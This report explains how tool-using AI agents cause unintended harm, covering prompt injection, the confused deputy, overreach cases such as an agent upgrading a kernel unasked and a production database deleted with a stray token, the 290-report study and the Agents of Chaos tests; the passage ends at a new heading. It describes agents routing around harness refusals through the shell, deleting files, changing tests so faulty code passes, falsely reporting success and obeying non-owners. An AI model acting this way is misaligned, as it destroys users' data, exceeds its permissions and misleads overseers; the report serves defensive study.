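# How AI agents with unrestricted tools come to install software, leak data and change systems

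## How an AI agent acts through a shell, an email account and a package manager

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. A tool is a function the model can call to act outside the conversation, for instance to look up a weather forecast, edit a document, run a command or send an email. Agents that write software have millions of users. Others answer email, make bookings or help engineers respond to outages.

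Most agents run with the access of whoever started them, which is usually far more than the task requires. Since 2024, users and researchers have reported agents that wiped files, leaked passwords or broke a machine's settings while working on harmless tasks. These actions are unintended, meaning that the person who set the task neither asked for them nor would have approved them. Attackers sometimes caused them, but often no attacker was involved.

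In a hypothetical example, Nora manages a small language school and runs an agent on her office laptop. She asks it to make a chart of this term's attendance and email it to the six teachers. The task needs one spreadsheet, charting software and one email.

### The agent loop

The language model in Nora's agent only produces text. A second program, the harness, carries out the model's tool calls and returns the results to it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of the available tools into a prompt, which it sends to the model. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model replies with a message to the user instead of another tool call.

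For Nora's chart, the model might first request a list of the files in her folder, then the contents of the spreadsheet. When it tries to draw the chart, it gets an error because the laptop has no charting software, so it requests an installation. It then draws the chart, searches her mailbox for the teachers' addresses and sends the message. Nora writes one sentence at the start and reads one at the end, and the model chooses each step in between based on the result of the last one. This task would take only seven or eight calls, but Bolin notes that an agent could make "hundreds of tool calls in a single turn", where a turn is the period between a user's message and the reply.

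A tool call is only a proposal until the harness, the program surrounding the model, executes it. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) presents a harness built around this separation between what the model proposes and what the harness authorises. The separation makes the harness the natural place for a check, and many harnesses ask for the user's approval before executing a call.

The results of the agent's actions, such as file contents, error messages and the bodies of emails, go into the same prompt as Nora's request. The prompt has a maximum length, and when a session nears it, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the manual for that company's coding agent, warns that instructions from early in the conversation can get lost. If Nora began a long session by telling the agent to leave the enrolment files alone, the summary could omit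 that instruction, and the model would no longer see it.

### Inherited rights and least privilege

Tools differ greatly in what they let a model do. One tool in Bolin's example fetches weather alerts for a given latitude and longitude, and the worst a model can do with it is request alerts for the wrong place. The same list includes a shell tool, whose main argument is a command. A shell is a text interface for giving commands to an operating system, so this tool lets the model run any program on the machine that the account is allowed to run.

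Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* why a harness has less control over shell commands than over its own file-reading tool. The harness contains the tool's code, so it can check which file each call names and refuse the call. It does not contain the code of the programs that a shell command starts. It can inspect the text of the command, but the text may reveal little about the effect. In their example, an agent builds a software project that includes a malicious component. The component reads the user's private key and alters the shell's settings, while the approval request on the screen shows an ordinary build command.

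A shell command has the rights of the account that runs it. By default, the operating system treats a command from Nora's agent the same as one she typed herself. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." On Nora's laptop, the agent can reach the payroll file and the students' home addresses. It can also use her saved credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove her right to use a system. She stored them to avoid logging in to the school's website and shared drive every morning. The agent can also use her network connections to the office machines and the open internet. It has unrestricted tool access, meaning that only the rights of her account limit what its tools can do. She could restrict it with a sandbox, which confines a program to certain files and networks, or with egress control, which limits the outside destinations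 the machine may contact.

This arrangement breaks the principle that security engineers call least privilege. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* stated that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The first benefit it named was limiting the damage from "an accident or error", although people often read the rule as a defence against intruders. The rule is therefore worth following even if nobody attacks Nora's agent.

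The rule is hard to follow with an agent because someone has to know what the job requires before it begins. That is possible with a payroll program, which does the same thing every month. Nora's agent draws a chart on Friday and may sort invoices on Monday, and she finds it useful because she doesn't have to list the steps. If she grants it enough rights for every job she might give it, it will have more than it needs for any one of them. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of software risks, calls this kind of surplus "excessive agency."

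### What the shell, the package manager and the mailbox each add

With a shell, the agent can change files and settings. It can save the chart, but it can also overwrite the attendance spreadsheet or change a setting that stays changed after the session ends. Some of these changes can be undone. Claude Code, for example, copies a file before editing it so the user can restore the earlier version. According to Anthropic's manual, these copies cover only file changes, and actions on remote systems, such as databases, can't be undone this way. If Nora's agent reaches the school's online booking system through her saved login, its changes there remain until somebody reverses them by hand.

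A package manager downloads ready-made software, called packages, from a public registry such as PyPI or npm. Many packages depend on others, which the manager downloads too. A package may run code during installation, ordinarily with the rights of the account that installed it. So when the agent installs something to draw Nora's chart, it extends her trust to a number of programmers she has never heard of, in a single step that looks routine.

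An email account lets an agent both read and send messages. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of how agents get their authority, uses the inbox as its example of a tool that is both something to read and a source of hostile instructions. Anyone who knows Nora's address can put text in front of her agent. If the agent sends an attachment to the wrong recipient, that is data exfiltration, the movement of data to a place or person not entitled to it, whether or not anybody planned it.

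An agent with only one of these tools would be fairly easy to reason about, but Nora's has all three. It can read email from strangers, download and run code written by strangers, and email out whatever it finds on the disk.

### Escalation paths

An escalation path is a chain of available actions that leads from the assigned task to an effect nobody authorised. Each action can look reasonable. Suppose the attendance figures for one class are missing because its teacher keeps the register in a locked folder on the shared drive. The agent finds an administrator's login among Nora's saved credentials, gives all staff access to the folder, reads the register and completes the chart. The folder also contains the teacher's private notes on students, which all staff can now read.

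Nora could have done every one of those things herself, and no check failed. The case still fits Saltzer and Schroeder's definition of "unauthorized", which covers whatever happens against the wishes of the person who controls the information. They add that it may "possibly even" break the system's own constraints, so an action can be unauthorized without breaking them.

Security engineers have long used a similar phrase for a different problem. MITRE's *Privilege Escalation*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack and defence techniques, covers an adversary who is trying to gain higher-level permissions, such as an administrator's, commonly through a software flaw or a misconfiguration. The remedy is to fix the flaw or misconfiguration. Nora's laptop has neither to fix, because the account had the administrator's login from the start.

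*Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a paper on multi-agent systems, counts it as privilege escalation when malicious text causes an agent to "acquire or exercise" permissions beyond those its task requires. This definition combines two cases that differ in practice. A monitor that watches for accounts gaining new permissions would detect an agent that acquired some, but not one that used permissions it already had, as the agent did in many of the documented cases.

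### The confused deputy and prompt injection

Programs misused legitimate rights long before language models existed. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells "a nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The company wanted statistics on how they used it, so it gave the compiler the right to write files in the compiler's own directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one entered the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the compiler to write to that file because it had the right to write in the directory, and the billing information was lost.

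Hardy asks who was to blame. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong later, when somebody gave the compiler a new right for an unrelated purpose. From then on the compiler, which Hardy says "serves two masters", ran with both the customer's authority and its own, and could not mark which of them a given write relied on. He proposed replacing file names with capabilities, unforgeable tokens that both identify a file and permit its use. A customer would hand over a token for the output file, and a customer with no token for the billing file could not direct output into it.

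AI agents can easily become confused deputies. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salary. The agent is a confused deputy if it fetches the salaries because it has permission to access them, even though the employee does not. At Nora's school, a teacher could find out what the others earn by asking the agent, without tricking anyone, if the agent answered with Nora's rights instead of the teacher's.

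Prompt injection lets people other than the user direct an agent. They hide instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve it. In Nora's case, the agent opens a stranger's message while searching her mailbox for the teachers' addresses. Text in the message that would not be visible on her screen tells the agent to send the student list to an outside address. The agent can do this because it has both the list and access to her mail account. *Delegation Without Trust* describes the problem this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

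Surapani and colleagues separate two records that help locate the failure. One traces authority from Nora to her agent to the mail server, and the other traces content from its origin to its destination. The stranger appears only in the record of content, because Nora delegated nothing to him. The injection succeeds if nothing compares the two records before the message goes out.

David C doubts that anyone can close this gap the way database engineers closed a similar one. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data, such as a name. Engineers largely solved that with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the field's contents as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation between commands and data, because it receives everything as one sequence of tokens, or fragments of words, and predicts the next. He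 therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to limit what it can do once confused. He also passes on the rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Under that rule, Nora's agent could do nothing privileged while handling the stranger's message. This would be less convenient for her, since the agent could no longer read her mailbox and act on what it found in one run.

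Models have become better at resisting attacks. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, reports that attack success rates keep falling but are still above zero. How reassuring this is depends on the deployment. A stranger whose attack on Nora's agent fails can send it another email at no cost.

### Error, manipulation and overreach

Anthropic's *Secure deployment*, a guide to running its agents safely, attributes unintended actions to prompt injection or model error. The cases support adding a third cause, overreach, in which an agent pursues a task past the task's limits.

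Nora's agent makes an error when it mixes up two file names and saves the chart's data over the term's attendance records, which doesn't help with the chart and which nobody wanted. A similar mistake by a chatbot produces a wrong sentence. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) observes that an agent acts with the user's privileges, so a small deviation in how it interprets its instructions can end in deleted data or a completed payment. In manipulation, somebody else supplies the goal, as the stranger did by email.

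Overreach occurs when an agent understands the task and nobody has interfered, but it takes a route the user would have refused. Nora's agent did this when it opened the locked folder. A real case came to light in Australia in August 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), relaying an ABC News report, said that an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system without approval to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The user got what they had asked for, but the assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change.

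Some researchers, including Zhong and colleagues, count it as a mistake when an agent widens the scope of its task. An observer may find it impossible to distinguish this from an ordinary error, such as mixing up file names. It is still useful to separate the two because they may change differently as models improve. A more capable model should mix up fewer file names, but it will also find more routes to a goal.

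Clinton describes an instance of this at Anthropic. The company had an agent for security incidents that could read production logs, post in the company's chat and draft documents, but had no access to code. In November 2025 the team moved it to a newer model and left everything else unchanged, including its tools, permissions and prompts. During an incident soon afterwards, the agent found the root cause before the human on call arrived, then messaged another agent that had access to the code and asked it to write the fix. A person reviewed the change before it went live, and Anthropic has since made such exchanges a regular practice, so the action was hardly unintended if the test is what the owner would have approved. But the agent had gone from read-only access to a proposed change in production code through a chat tool that everyone had regarded as harmless, and no one had identified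 that route beforehand. Clinton advises setting an agent's access without relying on what today's model seems unable to do.

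## System and file changes nobody asked for: one broken computer and 290 public reports

One of the earlier public cases of overreach dates from autumn 2024. Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used a homemade agent for small administrative jobs. The agent was Anthropic's model Claude in a simple harness that let it run shell commands and see their output. Shlegeris wanted to reach his desktop computer from his laptop but didn't know the desktop's address on his network. He asked the agent to find the desktop and log in under his username through SSH, a standard way of running commands on another computer over a network. Then he walked away and forgot he had started the agent.

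### A login that turned into a system upgrade

Neowin's *Rogue AI goes Admin-mode, installs updates that the PC could never reboot* quotes Shlegeris's post about what he found ten minutes later. The agent had located the desktop and logged in, which was all he had asked for. It had then looked up system information and started to upgrade the software, including the Linux kernel, the core program of the operating system. The upgrade was slow, so the agent investigated the delay. When the upgrade succeeded, the machine still did not have the new kernel, and the agent edited the settings of the boot loader, the program that starts the kernel when the computer powers up. Shlegeris "was amused enough to just let it continue", and afterwards the computer no longer booted.

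The request was for a single login, but the account allowed much more. On an ordinary Linux machine, replacing the kernel and changing the boot settings require administrator rights, so the account must have been able to use them. The agent got those rights by logging in as Shlegeris, without having to break or bypass anything.

Nothing in the harness marked when the task was complete. After the login succeeded, the model could have ended the run by reporting back, but it produced another command. Each later step dealt with something the previous one had turned up, such as a slow upgrade or a missing kernel. A system administrator would recognise all of it as ordinary maintenance, and someone who had requested an upgrade might have been pleased with most of it.

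Shlegeris says the agent carried out the upgrade and changed the boot settings before he returned, while nobody was watching. He then watched the agent and let it continue. Boot settings take effect only at the next start, so he may still have had time to restore the old ones. He did not describe what the agent did after that, so it is unclear which change kept the computer from starting. The agent's actions during the ten unattended minutes are good evidence of overreach, but the broken computer is weaker evidence because Shlegeris could have stopped the agent by then and chose not to.

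Neowin's introduction wrongly reports that Shlegeris asked the agent to perform routine duties that included updating software. If he had asked for updates, the upgrade would have been part of the task and only the change to the boot settings would have been a mistake. The agent also interpreted his command correctly and carried it out before doing anything else, contrary to the article's suggestion of a programming error or a misinterpreted command.

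### How researchers collected and sorted the reports

Shlegeris's case shows that an agent can do this, but one anecdote is not much to plan by. Zhong and colleagues, who work on operating systems and storage, collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 in which an agent misused its access to files. Their study, written for the operating systems conference SOSP 2026, covers only agents that run on the user's own machine and what they did to the files there. It excludes damage to online databases or mailboxes.

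Of the 290 reports, 205 are GitHub issues, which are public bug reports filed on a software project's page. Another 31 come from social media, 25 from the makers' product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue of software flaws. The reports concern 13 different harnesses. Claude Code accounts for 97, Codex for 61, the code editor Cursor for 37, Google's Gemini for 32, GitHub's Copilot for 28, and the other eight for 35. The researchers excluded duplicates and any report in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

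They then sorted the reports by how much harm each one documented. They counted 158 incidents, in which somebody confirmed harm, and 49 exploits, in which somebody demonstrated a working attack path. The remaining 83 were weaknesses, flaws whose consequences nobody had shown. For example, a wiped home directory would be an incident, while a settings rule that fails to block what it appears to block would be a weakness if a user noticed and reported it before it caused harm.

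The researchers read 100 of the reports by hand and defined labels for impact and cause so that all the reports could be compared. An AI agent then labelled all 290. Its labels served as a check on the researchers' own for the first 100 and as a first draft for the other 190. The researchers reviewed the agent's output and refined the definitions as they went. This is a sensible way to handle a few hundred bug reports, but for about two thirds of the sample the researchers saw the agent's labels before choosing their own, so small differences between the percentages probably don't mean much.

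### What the agents damaged

The impact figures combine the 207 incidents and exploits and exclude the 83 weaknesses. For each measure, the researchers also excluded reports that lacked the relevant information, so the base is at most 207 and varies by measure.

Of the reports in which the type of operation was clear, 44% involved overwriting. Agents replaced working source code with placeholder stubs, replaced real data with generated data, or emptied files. An overwritten file keeps its name and location, so a user who looks only for deleted files will miss the damage. Deletion made up 39% of the reports and included entire drives, home directories and personal documents in cloud storage. The remaining 17% were leaks of secrets such as access keys and passwords.

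In 42% of the reports with a known location, the harm reached beyond the project folder, where the user had started the agent: 15% involved system files, 14% the user's other files and 13% secrets. Agents often have a legitimate reason to leave the project folder, because programs read settings from the user's home directory and package managers install software in shared locations. One agent that was installing an add-on corrupted the settings file and then deleted it, along with the configuration and access tokens for every other add-on. Another tried to fix a missing component and removed the whole set of programming tools. In the other 58%, the damage stayed inside the project folder, so restricting the agent to that folder would not have prevented it.

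Zhong and colleagues found that in 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was clear, it carried on as if nothing had happened. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. In 21% the agent acknowledged the harm and apologised. In 11% it made false statements, such as reporting bugs as fixed when none were, inventing test results or making up recovery steps. The researchers call this lying, but a bug report can show only that the statement was untrue. Whether the agent carried on or made false statements, its closing message is not evidence that the work went well.

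Among the reports with a known outcome, 40% described harm that the user could not fully reverse. The loss was total in 23% and partial in 17%, where it was typically recent work that the user had not yet saved to a version history. In another 29%, the user recovered with substantial effort, for instance from backups, and in 31% the user recovered easily. Leaked secrets are hard to place on any such scale, because a user can replace a leaked password but cannot make the person who received it forget what they have already read.

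### What the reports cannot show

These figures can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because no public record shows how many sessions went without trouble. With so many people using coding agents, 158 confirmed incidents in about two years could mean that the agents almost never fail, or that they fail constantly in ways people dismiss or never notice. The figures can't be used to rank products either. Claude Code appears in more than three times as many reports as Copilot, but that could reflect how many people use each one, what they let it do, and whether they have a convenient public place to complain.

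People choose whether to write such reports, which skews some of the percentages. A user who restores a file in ten seconds has little reason to write about it, so the 40% for irreversible harm is probably too high for mishaps in general. In the reports with the relevant information, users noticed the damage at once in 83% of cases, later in 10%, and never in 8% (the figures add up to 101 because of rounding). The 8% is probably too low, because people can't report what they haven't noticed. Those cases are in the sample only because security researchers wrote them up, usually to demonstrate the silent theft of credentials.

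Another complication is that nearly a quarter of the 207 reports are exploits. A researcher who shows that an agent can leak a key has documented a real danger, but the leak didn't happen during ordinary work. The 17% for leaked secrets presumably includes many such demonstrations, and the figures for overwriting and deletion include fewer.

The individual reports also vary in quality. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one person writes that they asked Codex to delete unnecessary files in a project folder and that it began erasing the laptop's main drive. They noticed only when error messages appeared about files the agent lacked permission to delete, and they put the loss at 700 gigabytes. The story is plausible and resembles others in the study, but it is one person's recollection, written while they were still trying to rescue the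 drive. A collection of such accounts can show which kinds of failure exist, but it can't reliably show how common each one is.

### Causes in the model, the harness and the user

Zhong and colleagues counted causes across all 290 reports, including the weaknesses. One report can have several causes, so the counts add up to more than 290.

| Where the cause lies | Cause | Reports (of 290) |
|---|---|---|
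| Model (168) | Wrong action | 130 |
| | Instruction not followed | 56 |
| | Prompt injection | 21 |
| Harness (218) | Guardrail failed | 147 |
| | Policy too rigid | 130 |
| User (105) | Action approved automatically | 80 |
| | Approval request uninformative | 31 |

The reports describe several kinds of wrong action. In 76 reports the model pursued the wrong goal, for example by deleting files that the user wanted archived or renamed, or by changing a test so that faulty code would pass it. In 50 it understood the goal but widened the scope. One user asked an agent to find a file in the project, and it searched the entire home directory. Another asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. In 27 reports the model misused a tool. One agent tried to delete a file whose name was a single character, the shell's shorthand for the user's home directory,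 and deleted the home directory. Shlegeris's agent would belong with the cases of widened scope, the study's closest match to overreach.

Prompt injection gets most of the attention from security researchers, but it appears in only 21 of the 290 reports, or about 7%. That share may understate the danger, because an attack that nobody notices produces no bug report. Still, protecting an agent only against attackers does not address most of the problems users report.

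Written instructions were weak protection. In 38 reports the model did not follow an instruction that was still in its prompt, and one agent wrote afterwards that it tends to "skip the step of checking the rules" when it concentrates on a problem. In another 28 reports the harness had removed the instruction from the prompt while shortening a long session. A better model may follow more of the rules in its prompt, but it can't follow a rule that the harness has removed, so the second problem needs a different remedy.

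The largest group of guardrail failures on the harness side, with 77 reports, arises because the harness has weaker control over shell commands than over its own tools. In some of these reports, the harness refused to open a protected file through its own tool, so the agent opened it through the shell. This requires no hostile intent, because a model trying to finish a task treats a refusal like any other error message and looks for another way to proceed. Makers added filters on shell commands partly to close this gap, but those filters failed in 52 reports.

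Sandboxes appear in 41 reports. Users complained that they blocked legitimate work, such as running tests or building a project, and did not protect the files inside them. When a command fails in a sandbox, several harnesses offer to run it again without one. After enough of these offers, users turn the sandbox off. The researchers found a similar pattern in the 130 reports about rigid policies. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

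Users contributed to the problem in 105 reports. In 80 of those, they had set the agent to run without asking, which programmers call "YOLO mode". Users who have the agent ask first may have to answer hundreds of requests in one session, nearly all of them harmless, and people who do that soon stop reading what they approve. Either way, most users would probably end up approving actions without checking them.

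The harness has the highest total in the table, but this is partly because of the sample. Reports of weaknesses, which are by definition flaws that have not yet hurt anyone, will mostly be about software, since a model's mistake usually comes to light through its consequences. The reporting channel matters too, because people file GitHub issues to ask the makers of a harness to fix something. The researchers were also proposing their own remedy, a filesystem called YoloFS that tracks what commands do to files. None of this makes the labels wrong, but we can't tell from the counts whether improving the model or the software around it would help more.

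### Why the text of a command does not establish its effect

Before the harness runs a shell command, a command filter compares the command's text with a list of patterns and, depending on the match, allows the command, refuses it or asks the user. When Zhong and colleagues compared six major harnesses, they found about 150 default rules in Claude Code, 122 in Copilot and none in Cursor. Copilot's rules take up 5,600 lines of code. That is a lot of code for a method that checks how a command is worded, when the user cares about what it does to the files.

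A command's wording is an unreliable guide to its effect. Almost any program that can write to a disk can also destroy what is on it, so if Nora, the school manager from the earlier example, forbids her agent to use the usual deletion command, the agent can still delete files in other ways. A single command can also do quite different things depending on its options, the folder it starts in and the contents of the files it reads. In some of the reports, a harness treated certain commands as safe, and attackers used those commands' options to write files or run their own code. Users can also join several commands in one line, so a filter has to separate them before it can check any of them.

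Scripts make this worse, because a three-word command can start a script without showing what the script does or downloads. A routine installation command can also pull in a malicious dependency without showing it.

Replacing the filter with a human reviewer does not solve the problem, because the reviewer sees the same text. The researchers show an approval request from Codex in which the task was to replace one word in one file. The model had written a dense line of shell code that tested whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. The user had to decipher it to know that it was harmless. One option was to approve the command and not be asked again about the editing program it used. A user who chose this to save time would have given standing permission for later edits by the same program.

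Filters still have some value. A model that makes a careless mistake will usually word the command in the ordinary way, which a filter can catch. The 52 reports include only the failures, because people don't file bug reports when a filter works. They do show that a user can't treat a filter as a guarantee. A guarantee requires a check at the point where the effect occurs, so that a rule protects a file from every program that tries to touch it, however the command was worded.

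### The deletion of 48,000 files

One incident dates from September 2026, six months after the study's reports end. A developer using Claude Code on Windows wrote on Reddit that the agent had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared from the site, as TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes, so this account relies on journalists' summaries of it.

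The developer was working on software that analyses historical data on stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the agent had instructions to copy the files it needed, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first ten of its eleven repair jobs went well. The last was to rebuild the test environment, a copy of the project that the developer called the mirror.

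Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, gives the most detailed account of what went wrong. The agent found that the existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to another place on the disk, in this case the live project. The script left the junctions in place but followed them and deleted the files it found in the live project. Its log recorded 55,550 deleted files. The developer attributed 7,332 of them to the old mirror, which the agent was right to delete, and the other 48,218 to the live project.

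A reviewer who read the script before it ran could have concluded that it cleared only the mirror. To see the danger, they would have needed to know about the junctions and how the script's deletion routine treated them. They would also have made only one approval decision, because a single tool call started the script, which then deleted more than 500 files a second.

The agent noticed that it had broken something, which agents did in only a minority of the 290 reports. It addressed the developer by name, told them to stop and read, and admitted the damage, but the script had already finished. The deletion had also reached the project's Git folder. Most developers use Git to keep a history of their files, which normally makes such accidents easy to reverse. InternetUA reports that a list of thousands of file names survived, but the stored contents and the history did not. The developer admitted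 to having no up-to-date copy on a remote server.

The facts fit an error better than overreach, although some of the coverage described an agent "going rogue", in TechRadar's phrase. Rebuilding the mirror required deleting the old one, and the agent tried to do only that. SC Media UK's headline, *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, describes the mechanism correctly. Reddit users mostly blamed the developer for working without a remote backup, a fair criticism that would also apply to many other people. Antipov adds that Claude Code's built-in sandbox, which could have limited the script's access to files, does not run on Windows without an additional Linux layer.

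The agreement between these reports is weak evidence, because SC Media UK and InternetUA both credit TechRadar's coverage and all of the numbers come from the same post. Antipov points out that nobody has independently confirmed the extent of the loss. The mechanism is more credible than the exact count because it is specific, technically ordinary and embarrassing for the person who described it.

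### PocketOS and its hosting company

The other well-known loss of 2026 happened at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings, payments and vehicle records for car rental firms. On Friday 24 April, an agent deleted its production database, which customers depend on. The founder, Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a little over 30 hours later. Railway, which hosted the database, replied through one of its staff, Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

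They agree on the main events. The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. During a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, it found mismatched credentials. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of storage. This required an API token, a credential that a program presents when it sends instructions to an online service. The agent found one in a file unrelated to the job and sent a single request. Railway's system accepted the token as valid and immediately deleted the production volume. According to Crane, the whole thing took nine seconds.

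This escalation path depended on the token, which Crane had created to add and remove web addresses for the company's services. He writes that he did not know it could also delete storage and would never have kept it on the machine if he had. The file protections discussed above would have made little difference to the deletion itself, which was an ordinary outgoing web request and touched no file on the user's computer.

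Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway's tokens can be limited. Crane writes that they have no limits by operation, environment or resource, so each one gives full control. Abdelwahab answers that Railway offers narrower tokens, for a single workspace or for a single project and environment, and that this one had access to the entire account. He concedes that the choice was not obvious when creating the token and that the easiest option gave the broadest access. On this evidence, Crane was wrong that no narrower token existed. But the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works more than what it can do there, and he mentions fine-grained permissions only for outside apps that act on a user's behalf. Crane wanted a token that could only manage web addresses, and it is unclear whether he could have created one.

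Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the backups. Crane reported that they had vanished with the volume, and he quoted Railway's documentation to show that the system worked this way. PocketOS restored its service from the latest copy he could find, which was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate disaster copies at another site even if a customer doesn't ask for them. Railway used its safeguards to recover the database, and he reports that PocketOS has all its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reported the recovery. Retellings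 that describe the data as permanently lost rely on Crane's post, which he wrote before anyone could tell him the data was recoverable.

Crane gives a good deal of weight to what he calls the agent's confession. When he asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken the rules it was given. A model writes such an answer after the event, in response to an angry question and the record of the session. It can list accurately what it did, but its explanation of why is newly generated text and should be read with caution. The rule it quoted also doesn't quite fit, since it prohibited destructive Git commands unless the user had asked for them, and this was a request to a hosting company. A person would understand that the rule also covered deleting a database. The rule did not stop the model, whether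 or not it had made that connection beforehand. Crane concludes that a system prompt can only serve as advice, and that the services an agent connects to have to enforce the limits.

Railway had built a suitable limit, but only for deletions made through its website. Customers who deleted a volume there had 48 hours to change their minds, while deletions through the API were immediate and permanent. Railway had designed the API for automated scripts, written by people who decide in advance what to delete. Abdelwahab writes that the company has since extended the 48-hour delay to API deletions.

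## Six agents with email and unrestricted shells: the Agents of Chaos study

In the cases so far, the user was usually the only person giving the agent instructions. An agent with an email address or a place in a group chat also gets requests from people who have no right to direct it. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) put six such agents online in February 2026 and invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. They call the person with administrative control over an agent its owner, and anyone else who communicates with it a non-owner. In most of the failures they report, an agent used its owner's access to do what a non-owner wanted.

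### OpenClaw and the test setup

All six agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people install on their own computer or a rented server. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, which runs on the host machine and connects the agent to messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Discord. The agent can run shell commands and operate a web browser. Users can also add "skills", extensions written by other people, which *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) lists among the system's security risks. On a personal computer, an OpenClaw agent can reach all local files, credentials and services by default.

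To avoid that, Shapira and colleagues gave each agent its own virtual machine, a simulated computer on a hosting company's servers. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, while Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had Proton email accounts and talked to people and to each other on Discord, a group chat service. All the agents had unrestricted shells, and some had administrator rights. The virtual machines kept the agents away from the researchers' own files, but an agent could still do anything inside its machine and send out whatever it found there.

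OpenClaw stores an agent's name, personality, operating instructions and long-term memory in ordinary text files. It inserts most of these files into the prompt at every turn, and the agent can edit all of them. An agent can therefore rewrite its own instructions, and other people can change them by persuading the agent to do it.

The agents did little on their own, and most of what they did began with a message from a person. OpenClaw can wake an agent every half hour or at set times, but scheduled jobs often failed to run until an upgrade on 10 February. Even after that, the agents rarely scheduled anything unless their owners told them to. The study is therefore better evidence of how agents respond to people than of what they do when left alone.

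In a revised text on the project's website, Shapira and colleagues add that the unrestricted shells departed from OpenClaw's default settings. The setup also departed from OpenClaw's security recommendations, which advise against letting several people use one agent and against giving untrusted people direct access to channels such as Discord. The February text does not mention these departures, which weaken the study as a criticism of OpenClaw. They matter less for the findings about email, because anyone who learns an agent's address can write to it. In one test, Shapira used only email to ask Doug and Mira to remember all their conversations with her, and each started a file that grew with every message. She then sent attachments of about 10 megabytes each. After ten of them the mail server stopped working, and the agents had not warned the owner.

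### The secret and the email reset

Wendler owned Ash. Shapira asked Ash whether it could keep a secret, then emailed it a fictional password to see whether it would tell Wendler. Ash agreed to keep the secret within limits. It then wrote in a public Discord channel that it would reply "silently via email only", revealing to everyone there that it had a secret. Shapira asked it to delete the email.

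Ash's email program had no command for deleting a single message. Ash suggested other solutions, including that Shapira delete her own copy, but she kept pressing. Ash then found that the program could reset the whole account, and warned her that this would delete every email. She told it to go ahead and confirmed when it asked, so it ran the reset. Ash lost access to its mail, and Wendler had to reinstall software that had taken a long time to set up.

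The shell made this possible, because Ash ran the email program from it and could use any command the program offered. Ash accepted Shapira's authority. It did ask for confirmation before a drastic step, as a careful agent should, but the request didn't protect the owner because it went to Shapira, who wanted the deletion.

Ash reported that the reset was complete and the secret was gone. But when Wendler checked the mailbox on Proton's website, the email was still there, because the reset had removed only the local email setup. The February text sometimes says that Ash deleted its mail server, and so does the project's website. The revised text corrects this to the local email client, which matches what Wendler saw.

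Shapira and colleagues point out that Ash could have asked her to change the password. They compare its behaviour to the frame problem, the old difficulty in AI of specifying what an action changes and what it leaves alone, and conclude that Ash didn't understand how the reset would affect its owner. The transcript only partly supports this. Ash expected the reset to delete every email, which was more damage than it caused, and still went ahead. It had considered the loss, but it let a non-owner accept that loss on Wendler's behalf.

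### The 124 email records

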